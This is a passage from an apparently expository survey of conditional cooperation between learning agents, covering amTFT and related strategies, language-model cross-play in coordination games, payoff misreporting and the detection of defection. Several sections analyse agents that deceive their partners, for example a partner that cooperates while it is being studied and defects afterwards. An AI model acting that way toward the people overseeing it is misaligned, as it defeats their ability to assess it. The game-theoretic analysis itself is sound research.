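Stastny and colleagues tested how much this matters for trained agents. They generalised amTFT so that its cooperative policy can maximise any chosen measure of joint payoff, which they call a welfare function. One version used the sum. The other subtracted a penalty for inequality,

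$$V_1+V_2-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|e_1-e_2|,$$

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' rewards that give more weight to recent ones, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The experiments used four games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins, the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and a new bargaining version of Coins. In the new game, two coins appear at a time. The players must step on one of them together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. Always collecting the joint coin maximises the sum of the players' rewards but benefits one player more. Under the inequality-averse measure, the worse-off player can take a coin alone from time to time.

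A score of 1 means a pair reached the best outcome by at least one of the two measures, and 0 means cooperation failed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly in cross-play when the agents had the same measure and sharply when they had different ones.

In the bargaining version of Coins, separately trained pairs scored 0.82 when both players maximised the sum and 0.95 when both were averse to inequality. When their measures differed, they scored 0.92 or 0.12, depending on which player had which measure. The debit probably explains the gap between 0.92 and 0.12. If the worse-off player is averse to inequality, it takes single coins that a partner maximising the sum counts as gains from defection. If the measures are swapped, the worse-off player does not take those coins, so its partner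 has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial measure.

Two experimental choices affect how far these figures carry over. The agents punish by minimising the partner's reward rather than by playing selfishly, which makes a mistaken punishment more harmful than in the original amTFT. The results also exclude training runs in Bach or Stravinsky that were meant to maximise the sum of rewards but settled on the equal outcome. Two designers who agree to maximise the sum but do not check whether training achieved it could still produce incompatible agents.

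### An agent that accepts several measures

The proposed remedy is an agent that has a set of acceptable measures and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another measure in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no measure in the set would explain.

In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose that both agents accept the sum and the equal outcome, and that one round is enough to notice a mismatch. They start out mismatched half the time, and each new draw leaves them mismatched half the time, so the expected number of lost rounds is

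$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1.$$

The expected loss is the same if only one agent is flexible. If the two sets have no measure in common, the agents never settle on the same one.

In the bargaining version of Coins, with one player's measure in the rows and the other's in the columns, the scores were:

| | Sum | Averse to inequality | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
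| Averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making either player flexible raises the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. But when both players maximise the sum, making the column player flexible lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.69, perhaps because the flexible agent spends time on the wrong measure or misreads its partner.

### What flexibility costs

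A flexible agent gives way to a partner who accepts only one measure. The designers of the two players in Bach or Stravinsky therefore face a game of their own, with these average payoffs once the agents have settled:

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A designer gains by deploying a strict agent when the other agent is flexible, so two flexible agents are not in equilibrium. If both agents are strict, they earn nothing.

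Stastny and colleagues argue that no cleverer design can remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose that player 1 follows its part of an equilibrium that maximises measure w, and player 2 follows its part of one that maximises w′. By the definition of equilibrium, neither player can earn more than it would have earned by adopting its partner's measure:

$$V_1(\pi_1^{w},\pi_2^{w'})\le V_1(\pi_1^{w'},\pi_2^{w'}), \qquad V_2(\pi_1^{w},\pi_2^{w'})\le V_2(\pi_1^{w},\pi_2^{w})$$

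(The paper's stricter limit, the smaller of a player's payoffs under the two measures, follows only when each player holds the measure that favours it.) If player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 on Stravinsky, the limits are 2 and 1, so their total is at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 when they agree on a concert. An agent that reaches a better outcome with such a partner can no longer be part of an equilibrium, so some partner can gain by becoming stricter.

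This kind of exploitation is milder than defection. Player 1's flexible agent can lose 2 points a round compared with its preferred concert, but it still earns 2, which is above its security level. The losses can be larger if the set includes a measure under which its owner does badly.

The promises then come out as follows:

| | amTFT with one measure | amTFT with several measures |
|---|---|---|
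| Cooperates with a copy | yes | yes, after a short search |
| Cooperates with another conditional cooperator | if their measures recommend compatible behaviour | if their sets overlap |
| Limits its losses to a defector | per round | per round, plus whatever the partner can pass off as another measure |
| Partner's best choice | cooperate on the agent's terms | insist on the accepted measure that suits the partner best |

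An agent with a single measure thus meets the guarantee about incentives even when it fails to cooperate with another well-meaning agent. A partner that best-responds to an agent that always goes to Bach will also go to Bach. Cooperation fails when the partner is as inflexible as the agent. The flexible version also requires each designer to know the other player's true rewards, which that player may have reason to misreport.

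### Language models in cross-play

Language models have learned from much of the same text. Recent experiments show that this helps them find common ground in some games, but that in others even a shared goal and a shared model are not enough.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used games in which both players receive the same reward. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 10. The first player can switch on a light with no penalty, or give up 5 to let the second player see the animal. Without an agreed code, the best choice is to show the animal, which guarantees a net reward of 5. Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model described its own convention as the natural one in its written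 reasoning.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. The share of games in which GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, because it relied on a code that it applied inconsistently. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

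Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same written principle of avoiding arbitrary conventions. The models consistently revealed the animal, and failure rates fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players could have developed a convention during play, the principle led them to keep choosing the safe option. The principle, like a common measure of joint payoff, works only if independent designers adopt it beforehand.

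Copies can also fail because they are too alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they were copies helped two copies of a model when they had to make the same choice. This knowledge hurt when they had to take different roles, and it also hurt some models in a version of Bach or Stravinsky. amTFT avoids part of this problem because training gives each player's position its own policy.

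Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four older open-weight models in every combination. In a Bach or Stravinsky game, eleven of the twelve ordered pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred option, even though the second player had information showing that it would earn more from the other one. The first player's preferred option was also listed first in the prompt, so the models may have shared a tendency to choose whatever came first, which prevents deadlock but favours one player.

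In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the three larger models cooperated with one another in every round, but any pairing with the smallest model ended in defection. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models no longer cooperated reliably even with copies of themselves. Their cooperation with one another therefore depended on a shared response to the original two words.

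*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched six language models in all combinations across four social dilemmas. When the models played repeatedly with the same partners, they achieved on average 59 per cent of the gain that full cooperation offers over mutual defection. In a simulated population whose users gradually switched to the models that earned more, the figure rose to 99 per cent. This selection favours models that do well with the others still in use, so the higher figure is little evidence of how they would do with a newcomer from outside that population.

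## Knowing what the partner wants

An amTFT agent needs to know its partner's payoffs to decide what counts as cooperation and how long to punish. These payoffs were given in the calculations so far, but an agent that meets a stranger has to find them out, and the stranger may benefit if it gets them wrong.

### Where the partner's rewards come in

amTFT uses the partner's rewards at every stage: to train both of its policies, to calculate debits and to set the length of punishments. Stastny and colleagues accordingly list the other player's rewards as something amTFT requires both in training and after deployment.

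The agents in Jacq, Perolat and colleagues' *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (2019) start without knowing what the other players want, but they see every reward those players receive and learn from this how much a player gains by defecting and loses when punished. This method needs rewards that the agents can see, such as points on a shared scoreboard, so it would not work for a firm's profit from a deal, which outsiders seldom see.

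CCC needs to know less about what the partner wants. It uses the partner's rewards in training but follows only its own during play. The theorem's claim that the partner doesn't benefit from defecting also depends on the partner's rewards, because it assumes that mutual defection gives the partner less reward than mutual cooperation. If that assumption is false, CCC behaves the same way, but the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate.

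### A punishment that is too short

Suppose an amTFT agent uses 1 as its partner's payoff from mutual defection when the true payoff is 2.5, perhaps because the partner has another source of income to fall back on. All other payoffs are as before.

With δ at 0.9, the agent punishes each defection for two rounds. It expects each round of punishment to lower the partner's payoff by 2, but the real loss is 0.5. A constant defector now gets 5, 2.5, 2.5, repeating, which averages 10/3 a round. That is more than the 3 it would get from cooperation, so a self-interested partner would choose to defect constantly. The agent then averages 2/3 a round. It would average the same against a constant defector who really got 1 from mutual defection, but a self-interested partner with those payoffs would not choose to defect constantly.

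Without discounting, k rounds of punishment deter the partner if 0.5k is greater than 2. Four rounds leave it indifferent, so the agent needs at least five. With discounting the condition is

$$0.5\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^k) > 2,$$

which takes six rounds when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.8 or less, even permanent defection is too weak. If mutual defection is worth 3 to the partner, a punishment costs it nothing, and a constant defector averages

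$$\frac{5+3k}{k+1} = 3+\frac{2}{k+1},$$

which is above 3 for every k.

The safety factor α, by which amTFT multiplies the debit, helps only if it is large enough to make up for the error. Setting α to 2 lengthens the punishment to three rounds. Lengthening it to six requires an α of about 3.7, because the agent overestimates the partner's loss in each round fourfold.

Misjudging the temptation to defect can be even worse. If the agent thinks that defecting on a cooperator earns the partner 3, the same as cooperating, it calculates a debit of zero and never punishes. The table shows these cases for δ = 0.9. Each entry in the first two columns gives the partner's payoff for defecting on a cooperator, followed by its payoff for mutual defection.

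| True payoffs | Payoffs the agent assumes | Rounds of punishment | Constant defector's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 2.5 | 5 and 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 | 6 | 2.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 and 3 | 5 and 1 | 2 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 1 | 3 and 1 | none | 5 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is more robust to such errors because it keeps defecting until the partner cooperates. If mutual defection is worth 2.5, a constant defector gets 5 once and 2.5 in every round after that. When δ is 0.9, this is worth 27.5, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. CCC also holds a constant defector to 2.5 a round in the long run, provided its slack is small. Neither strategy requires calculating how long a punishment should last.

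### Reasons to misreport

A designer can't rely on the other designer to report honestly what its agent wants, because the other designer benefits if that agent seems easier to punish than it is. If mutual defection is worth 2.5 to the agent, its designer gains a third of a point per round by claiming it is worth 1.

The partner gains even more if its designer understates the temptation to defect, as the last row of the table shows. Less blatant lies also work against the working version of amTFT, because it punishes only when the total debit exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the designer reports that defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.1. Each defection then adds only 0.1 to the total debit, and the first 30 go unpunished.

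A false report can also change which outcome the agent treats as cooperative. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, players 1 and 2 receive 4 and 1 at Bach and 2 and 2 at Stravinsky, so an agent that maximises the sum chooses Bach. If player 2's designer triples all of its reported payoffs, the totals become 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, and the agent switches. Player 2's real payoff rises from 1 to 2, and player 1's falls from 4 to 2.

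Maximising the product of the payoffs removes this particular trick, since tripling one player's payoffs triples every product and leaves the best choice unchanged. But player 2 can claim that Bach is worth nothing to it. If p is the probability of going to Bach, the agent then maximises

$$(2+2p)\cdot 2(1-p) = 4(1-p^2),$$

and chooses Stravinsky every time. Player 2 gets 2 instead of the 1.5 that an honest report would have brought. The two designers in this example agree on how to measure joint payoff, so the problem is separate from the disagreements over measures described earlier.

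In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché call known rewards "perhaps the most restrictive" of their assumptions. Their agent is in the same family as amTFT but keeps learning during play. It learns to punish by minimising the partner's reward, so a false report of that reward could misdirect the punishment as well as shorten it.

One option is to give the agent beliefs about the partner's rewards instead of a single estimate. Suppose mutual defection is worth 1 point to some partners and 2.5 to others, and a false alarm occurs about once in every 100 rounds of cooperation. The agent loses 2 points in each round of mistaken punishment, so punishing for six rounds instead of two loses it about 0.08 points a round on average. But two-round punishments fail to deter the second type of partner, and the agent then loses about 2.3 points a round whenever it meets one. The longer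 punishment is better if more than roughly 3.5 per cent of partners are of that type.

The other direction is mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. A crude rule for the length of punishments is to ignore all reports and always punish for six rounds, so that nobody gains by lying about mutual defection. Finding a rule for the cooperative policy is harder, because an agent cannot maximise a joint payoff without some information about the partner's share.

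### What behaviour reveals

An agent could infer what its partner wants by watching the partner's behaviour instead of asking. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that future cooperative agents should use ideas from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour, and a second player makes this ambiguity worse.

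Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. An observer who sees both hunt stag can infer that neither would gain by switching alone. The observer learns nothing about what they would get if both hunted hare, which could be −1, −10 or any other number.

A conditional cooperator is in much the same position, because the payoff from mutual defection determines how long it has to punish, and it never sees mutual defection while cooperation lasts. It can still infer something about that payoff from the threat that sustains cooperation. If a partner with δ = 0.9 understands grim trigger and cooperates with it, mutual defection must be worth no more than about 2.78 to that partner. If the partner cooperates under the milder threat of two rounds of punishment, the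 limit falls to about 1.83, so cooperation under a weaker threat gives more information about the payoff.

One common remedy is to assume that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Its occasional odd choices then show how much it values the alternatives. In Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi's *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds in this noisy way. If the leader cooperates with probability q, the odds that the follower defects are

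$$\frac{\Pr(\text{defect})}{\Pr(\text{cooperate})} = \exp\big(\eta\,[\,q(T-R)+(1-q)(P-S)\,]\big).$$

Here η measures how sharply the follower responds to its rewards. The follower's payoff is T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

A leader that never changes q learns only one number about four unknown payoffs, however long it watches. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that observes only one fixed pair of policies can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) has a similar result for games with states. It gives conditions under which behaviour determines the rewards uniquely, and when they fail, an observer can only narrow the rewards down to a set.

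A leader can do better by varying its policy to see how the follower reacts. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm picks the policies whose responses should be most informative. It starts with an exploration phase, which can be long because its length grows exponentially with η and with the size of the rewards. After that, its expected loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/K), where K is the number of rounds and d is the number of unknown quantities in the follower's rewards. No algorithm can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated game between rangers and poachers, the algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better.

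This would still not tell amTFT how long to punish. The odds above depend on T − R and P − S, but the partner loses R − P in each round of punishment. Suppose one partner has the usual payoffs and another gets an extra 1.5 whenever the agent defects, so that its P is 2.5 and its S is 1.5. P − S is 1 for both, and they respond identically to every q, yet the first needs two rounds of punishment and the second needs six. A partner that treats each round separately never chooses whether to be punished, so its choices cannot show how much it loses from punishment. The leader in Bergerault and colleagues' setting does not need this information, because its own payoff depends only on how the follower responds. An agent that relies on threats does need it, unless it can assume in advance how the partner's payoffs in different situations are related.

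A partner that looks ahead does reveal the difference, since the first would cooperate if threatened with two rounds of punishment and the second would not. An agent could therefore lengthen its punishments until the defections stop. Bergerault and colleagues leave open the problem of learning in games with states, and their guarantee does not cover a follower that plans over many rounds.

### A partner that knows it is being studied

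A partner that looks ahead also has a reason to mislead the agent. If it knows that the agent will settle on the shortest punishment that works, it can cooperate under the two-round threat while the agent is experimenting, then start defecting once the agent has fixed the length. The partner loses about a third of a point a round during the experiment and gains that much in every round afterwards.

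*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) works out how far such deception can go. In one example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader earns 1 from (Up, Left) and nothing otherwise. The follower earns 1 from (Down, Left), nothing from (Up, Left), and a fixed amount from Right.

If Right is worth 0.1 to the follower, the leader does best by playing Up 90 per cent of the time, which leaves the follower just willing to choose Left. The leader then earns 0.9 and the follower 0.1. But if the follower consistently acts as though Right were worth 0.9, the leader learns to play Up only 10 per cent of the time, and then the leader earns 0.1 and the follower 0.9.

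Their general result is that a follower can steer a learning leader to almost any outcome that gives the leader at least its security level, but not to one that gives it less. Suppose we treat a long Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds as one large game, in which the agent learns which complete strategy to commit to. A deceptive partner could then defect in nearly two thirds of the rounds while the agent cooperates throughout. The partner would average about 4.3 per round and the agent about 1, which the agent could have obtained without learning by always defecting.

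Bergerault and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the follower responds to its true rewards. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies the same temptation outside social dilemmas. In its setting, a regulator infers people's preferences from their choices and offers incentives based on them, so a person who already prefers the sustainable option may gain by imitating someone who does not. The analysis limits how elaborate the person's plans can be.

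*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives a more positive result, showing that an outside party can learn the players' rewards by paying them according to how they play and sending them signals. The players need not be in equilibrium, but they must be no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run they earn on average at least as much as the best single action would have earned them. A partner that keeps acting on false payoffs generally gives up too much reward to meet that condition. The method also requires someone who can pay the players, whereas a conditional cooperator can use only its own moves.

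### Guarantees without the partner's rewards

Guarantees about the agent's own payoff are the easiest to keep. Tit-for-tat's total in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma never falls more than 1 point below the security level, whatever the partner wants, and CCC's losses to a constant defector depend only on the agent's own rewards. amTFT loses this protection if it underestimates the temptation to defect, because it then fails to punish. Morri and colleagues avoid that failure by having the agent measure how much a deviation lowers its own payoff. They restrict the method to two players so that the agent always knows whom to punish. However, their punishments have a fixed length, and the agent can't tell from its own rewards whether that length is enough to deter a particular partner.

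The promise about the partner's incentives survives only if the designer can put limits on the partner's rewards. If a defection gains the partner at most g and each round of punishment costs it at least m, a punishment of k rounds is long enough when

$$m\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^k) > g.$$

With δ at 0.9, g at 2 and m at 0.5, the punishment must again last six rounds. If the temptation payoff might be 6 instead of 5, g rises to 3 and the punishment to 11 rounds. The agent then loses 22 points to each false alarm, compared with 4 under two-round punishments. If the designer cannot rule out a partner that loses nothing from mutual defection, m must be set to zero, and no punishment is long enough to deter it.

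## Accurate detection of defection

Even an agent that knows its partner's rewards exactly has to judge from what it observes whether the partner has defected. The agent can raise a false alarm and punish a partner who cooperated, or miss a defection and go on cooperating.

An agent that raises false alarms can't guarantee that its copies will cooperate with each other, because two copies that keep punishing each other by mistake earn less than two cooperators. If it misses defections, it can't guarantee small losses to a defector, as happened to CCC in risky Pong. Either mistake can also mean that cooperation is no longer the partner's best choice, since a partner has no reason to cooperate if its defections go unpunished, and little reason if the agent punishes it whatever it does.

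### One threshold for two errors

Suppose that an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma estimates the debit afresh in every round. The true debit is 0 for cooperation and 2 for defection, but the estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent defects for three rounds, and the partner defects during those rounds too. Without discounting, the long-run averages are:

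| Threshold | False alarms per cooperative move | Defections detected | Cooperator's average | Constant defector's average | Agent's average against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 2.36 | 2.14 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 2.87 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 2.96 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 2.99 | 3.71 | 0.32 |

Raising the threshold benefits both partners who cooperate and partners who defect. A partner gets more reward by cooperating than by defecting only in the second and third rows. At a threshold of 3, the agent misses most defections, and at 0.5, it punishes cooperators so often that they get no more reward than defectors.

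Let f be the chance of a false alarm, p the chance of detecting a defection and k the length of the punishment. For every round in which the agent cooperates, an honest partner spends fk rounds under punishment on average, and a constant defector spends pk. Their averages are

$$\frac{3+fk}{1+fk} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5+pk}{1+pk},$$

and the first is larger when

$$k\,(p-2f) > 1.$$

With a detector that never errs, k must be greater than 1, as before. If false alarms are at least half as likely as detections, no punishment is long enough.

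Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this trade-off applies to amTFT's choice of α as well as its threshold, because a larger α also makes each false alarm more harmful.

### Small errors that add up

amTFT adds up its debits over many steps. Random errors in the debits partly cancel out, but a bias keeps growing. If each estimate is too high by 0.01 on average, an honest partner reaches a threshold of 4 after 400 steps, and Lerer and Peysakhovich's training games in Coins lasted 500 steps on average. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no bias would push the total past 4 in only about 7 per cent of games of that length, although a typical error would be ten times as large as the bias.

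A bias in the other direction delays punishment. If each estimate is too low by 0.01, the total is −4 after 400 steps of honest play. The partner can then gain 8 points instead of 4 before the agent punishes it.

A learned Q-function is prone to such bias because training corrects its estimates only for situations that come up. Two cooperative players in Coins never take each other's coins, so a network trained on their games has no thefts in its training data, although it will have to evaluate thefts during play.

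Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with this by adding a second stage of training. One player kept to the finished cooperative policy while the other followed a mixture of cooperative, defecting and random policies, so the data now included thefts. The network learned from these games by off-policy Bellman iteration, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the next state. Because the method is off-policy, the estimates can describe a player who cooperates from the next state onwards, even if the player in the data did something else.

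The retrained network was accurate enough to maintain cooperation in Coins, but rollouts worked better. Rollouts do not depend on which actions came up in training, and their average is unbiased given enough simulations of sufficient length. When the partner does what the cooperative policy would have done, the agent also skips the simulation and sets the debit to zero, so errors can build up only on the other steps.

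Eccles, Hughes and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019). Their agent used a "niceness network" to estimate how much a player's action changes the other player's expected reward. The agent learned these estimates from its partner's behaviour but also used them to judge its own actions. The estimates were uninformative for actions the partner rarely took, so they added a penalty that discouraged the agent from taking such actions. Without the penalty, cooperation in one of their larger games varied more between training runs.

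In 100 test games of Coins, the niceness network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and scores within 0.01 of zero to everything else. It therefore identified the harmful action but understated the harm, since the victim loses 2 points. Part of the gap probably arises because the network compares an action with what it expects from this partner in this position. If the partner is about to take the wrong coin, the expectation already includes much of the loss.

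### A baseline that the partner can move

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what happens when the baseline follows the partner's behaviour exactly. Suppose that the agent cooperates and the partner defects with probability x. The agent then expects 3(1 − x) in each round. A defection leaves it 3(1 − x) below that expectation, and a cooperative move leaves it 3x above. On average the partner's influence is

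$$-x\cdot 3(1-x) + (1-x)\cdot 3x = 0$$

for every value of x. A constant defector looks just as neutral as a constant cooperator.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) recognise this danger in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. Their agents keep a running balance of the benefit and harm that each player has done to the other, modelled on amTFT's total debit, and receive extra reward for repaying it in kind. They measure a partner's influence against its usual behaviour. A partner could easily manipulate this baseline if the agents updated it after every episode, so Zhou and colleagues train it on several past episodes. This slows the manipulation, but a partner whose behaviour worsens gradually could still move the baseline. amTFT avoids this weakness by comparing the partner with a fixed cooperative policy.

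### Detectors trained on examples

A detector can also learn from labelled examples to recognise defection. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to tell a cooperative policy from a defecting one by reading a sequence of game states. When they tested it on blends of the two policies, its output rose almost linearly with the share of cooperation, although its training data contained only the two extremes.

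The agent smooths the network's output so that it does not react to every error. In one of the two games, each new reading counted for 2 per cent of the running estimate. If the readings change immediately when the partner switches policy, the estimate takes 34 steps to get halfway to the new level and 114 to get nine tenths of the way. Wang and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly. The tests also provide little evidence about forms of cheating that do not resemble the defecting policy. In this game, defectors were mostly recognizable by their use of a beam that temporarily removes the other player.

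*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids labelled examples by training a network to choose actions for the partner that would harm the agent. In each situation, the network assigns a probability to each of the partner's n possible actions, with higher probabilities for more harmful ones. The partner's action counts as a defection if its probability is above 1/n. The agent can then give up some of its own reward to reduce the partner's, which players in the original Coins cannot do.

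In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, the method's results depended heavily on the detector. The two players in Coins earned 24.6 points between them with the trained detector network and 0.01 with a randomly initialised one, while the rest of the method stayed the same.

However, the rule for counting defections can count harmless actions as defections. The probabilities add up to 1, so unless they are all equal, at least one is above 1/n. If four harmless actions had probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the first would count as a defection. It would also receive the largest possible fine, because the size of the fine depends on how an action compares with the most harmful one available. The method did well in the games that Tang and colleagues tried, which they describe as relatively simple.

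Their agent also fines a partner less often if earlier fines have not reduced its defections. This saves money on a partner who will not change, but a partner who keeps defecting long enough can then continue almost without fines, even if the agent detects every defection.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) develops a test for whether a learned policy punishes defection, rather than whether a player has defected. An observer sorts the other player's past moves into cooperation and defection, then compares the policy's distribution of actions after each. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. This distance is 1 for tit-for-tat.

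The theory allows some labels to be wrong, provided that a minimum share on each side is correct. Wrong labels make the policy look less responsive than it is. If one label in ten is wrong on each side, the measured distance for tit-for-tat falls to 0.8, and if half are wrong, it falls to zero. A designer could use a test like this to check whether a trained agent is a conditional cooperator.

### Defecting below the threshold

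Suppose that every debit is exact and that an amTFT agent has a threshold of 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner can defect twice without punishment, gaining 4 points while the agent loses 6. A third defection brings a punishment that cancels the whole gain. Without discounting, the partner can never get more than 4 points ahead of what it would have earned from steady cooperation, which is less than 0.01 points a round over 500 rounds.

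The allowance is small because the agent keeps every debit until it has punished the partner for it. But this means false debits against an honest partner also accumulate, and in a long enough game they will cross the threshold. For this reason, a designer may let old debits decay.

Suppose that the total halves every ten rounds. A partner who defects once every ten rounds brings it to 2, then 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, but never above 4. The partner can therefore defect unpunished once every ten rounds, instead of twice per game. The partner gains 0.2 a round and the agent loses 0.3, the same as with a slack of 0.1 in CCC. Over 1,000 rounds the partner gains 200 points instead of 4. A larger α makes no difference, because this partner never triggers a punishment.

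An agent can also subtract a fixed amount from the total at every step, without letting it fall below zero. Subtracting 0.01 would cancel the bias in the earlier example. But when the debits are accurate, the subtraction excuses real thefts. Over 500 steps of Coins, it would let a careful partner gain 5 points in addition to the 4 that the threshold allows. At 1 point per theft, the partner could steal nine times, and the victim would lose 18 points.

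### Tests with known error rates

Statistical tests can quantify this trade-off but not remove it. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove limits on both kinds of error for their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly). One part of the algorithm learns a best response to the partner and compares its average reward with a fair target. The comparison allows for bad luck and incomplete learning, and this allowance shrinks as the evidence grows. If the average is too low even with this allowance, the agent switches to enforcing a fair division by punishing departures from it.

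If the partner's behaviour allows the agent to reach the fair target, the agent is unlikely ever to switch. If it keeps the agent below the target by more than a certain margin, the agent will probably switch within a set number of rounds. Neither guarantee covers a partner who keeps the agent below the target by less than that margin. The margin shrinks roughly with the cube root of the testing period, so halving the margin takes about eight times as many rounds. The proof covers repeated games with known rewards and partners whose behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent rounds.

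The lifetime test of Capitaine and colleagues keeps a running measure of the evidence that a partner is cheating. In a simple version, the measure starts at 1. After each move, the agent multiplies it by the probability that a particular cheat would make that move, divided by the probability that an honest partner would. If the partner is honest, the expected value of the measure never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the measure ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts.

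Capitaine and colleagues also give an upper limit on the expected time to detection, which depends on the size of the deviation. The table assumes that honest partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect by accident in 5 per cent of rounds and that the agent punishes once the measure reaches 100. It also assumes the agent's best case, in which the agent has tuned the test to the cheat's actual rate of defection. The cheat gains 2 points from each extra defection.

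| Cheat's rate of defection | Expected rounds until detection | Cheat's gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 66 | 13 |
| 10% | about 223 | 22 |
| 7% | about 1,220 | 49 |

A smaller deviation gains less per round but more in total before the agent detects it, because halving the excess roughly quadruples the time to detection. Permanent punishment still deters a sufficiently patient partner from all three. But in a game of 1,000 rounds, a partner who defects 7 per cent of the time will often reach the end undetected.

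### Learning tit-for-tat

Defection is even harder to detect when both players are learning during the game, because a cooperative learner may defect while trying out many actions before it settles on a policy. Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) for this situation. An L-TFT agent cooperates as long as its partner appears to be learning to cooperate, even if the partner does not yet cooperate well.

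L-TFT learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and a punishing policy that minimises the partner's reward. The agent sees its partner's actions and rewards but not the probabilities with which the partner chooses its actions, so it also keeps two models of the partner. For the first, the agent assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the sum of rewards, picks better actions more often than worse ones, and becomes less random over time. The agent estimates how random the partner was at the start. For the second, it learns to predict the partner's actions without assuming anything about the partner's aims.

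At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well the two models explain the partner's recent actions. It scores each model by the average log probability that the model gave to those actions. The flexible model will often score slightly higher by chance, so the agent recalculates the averages on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). With a cutoff q of 0.95, it rejects the hypothesis of cooperation if the flexible model fits better in about 95 per cent of the resamples. With a q of 0.55, it needs only 55 per cent, so a lower cutoff leads to more punishment. The agent averages the result with those of earlier episodes to make it more stable, and if it detects a defection, it punishes for one episode.

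Without a correction, this test would have produced false alarms in Coins. Two equally short paths to a coin should have the same value, but the learned values differ slightly, and a model with little randomness magnifies the difference. If the values are 10 and 9.9 and the model's temperature, which sets its randomness, is 0.01, the first path is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second under the model. A partner who took the second path would look like a defector. Clifton and Riché therefore treat values within 0.25 of each other as equal when calculating these probabilities.

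An L-TFT agent can also announce that it is punishing. Its partner then ignores what happens during the punishment and does not retaliate, which prevents the cycles of mutual punishment that can trap two amTFT agents. This relies on honest announcements, because a partner that falsely claimed to be punishing could defect without being punished.

### An exploiter that runs the test itself

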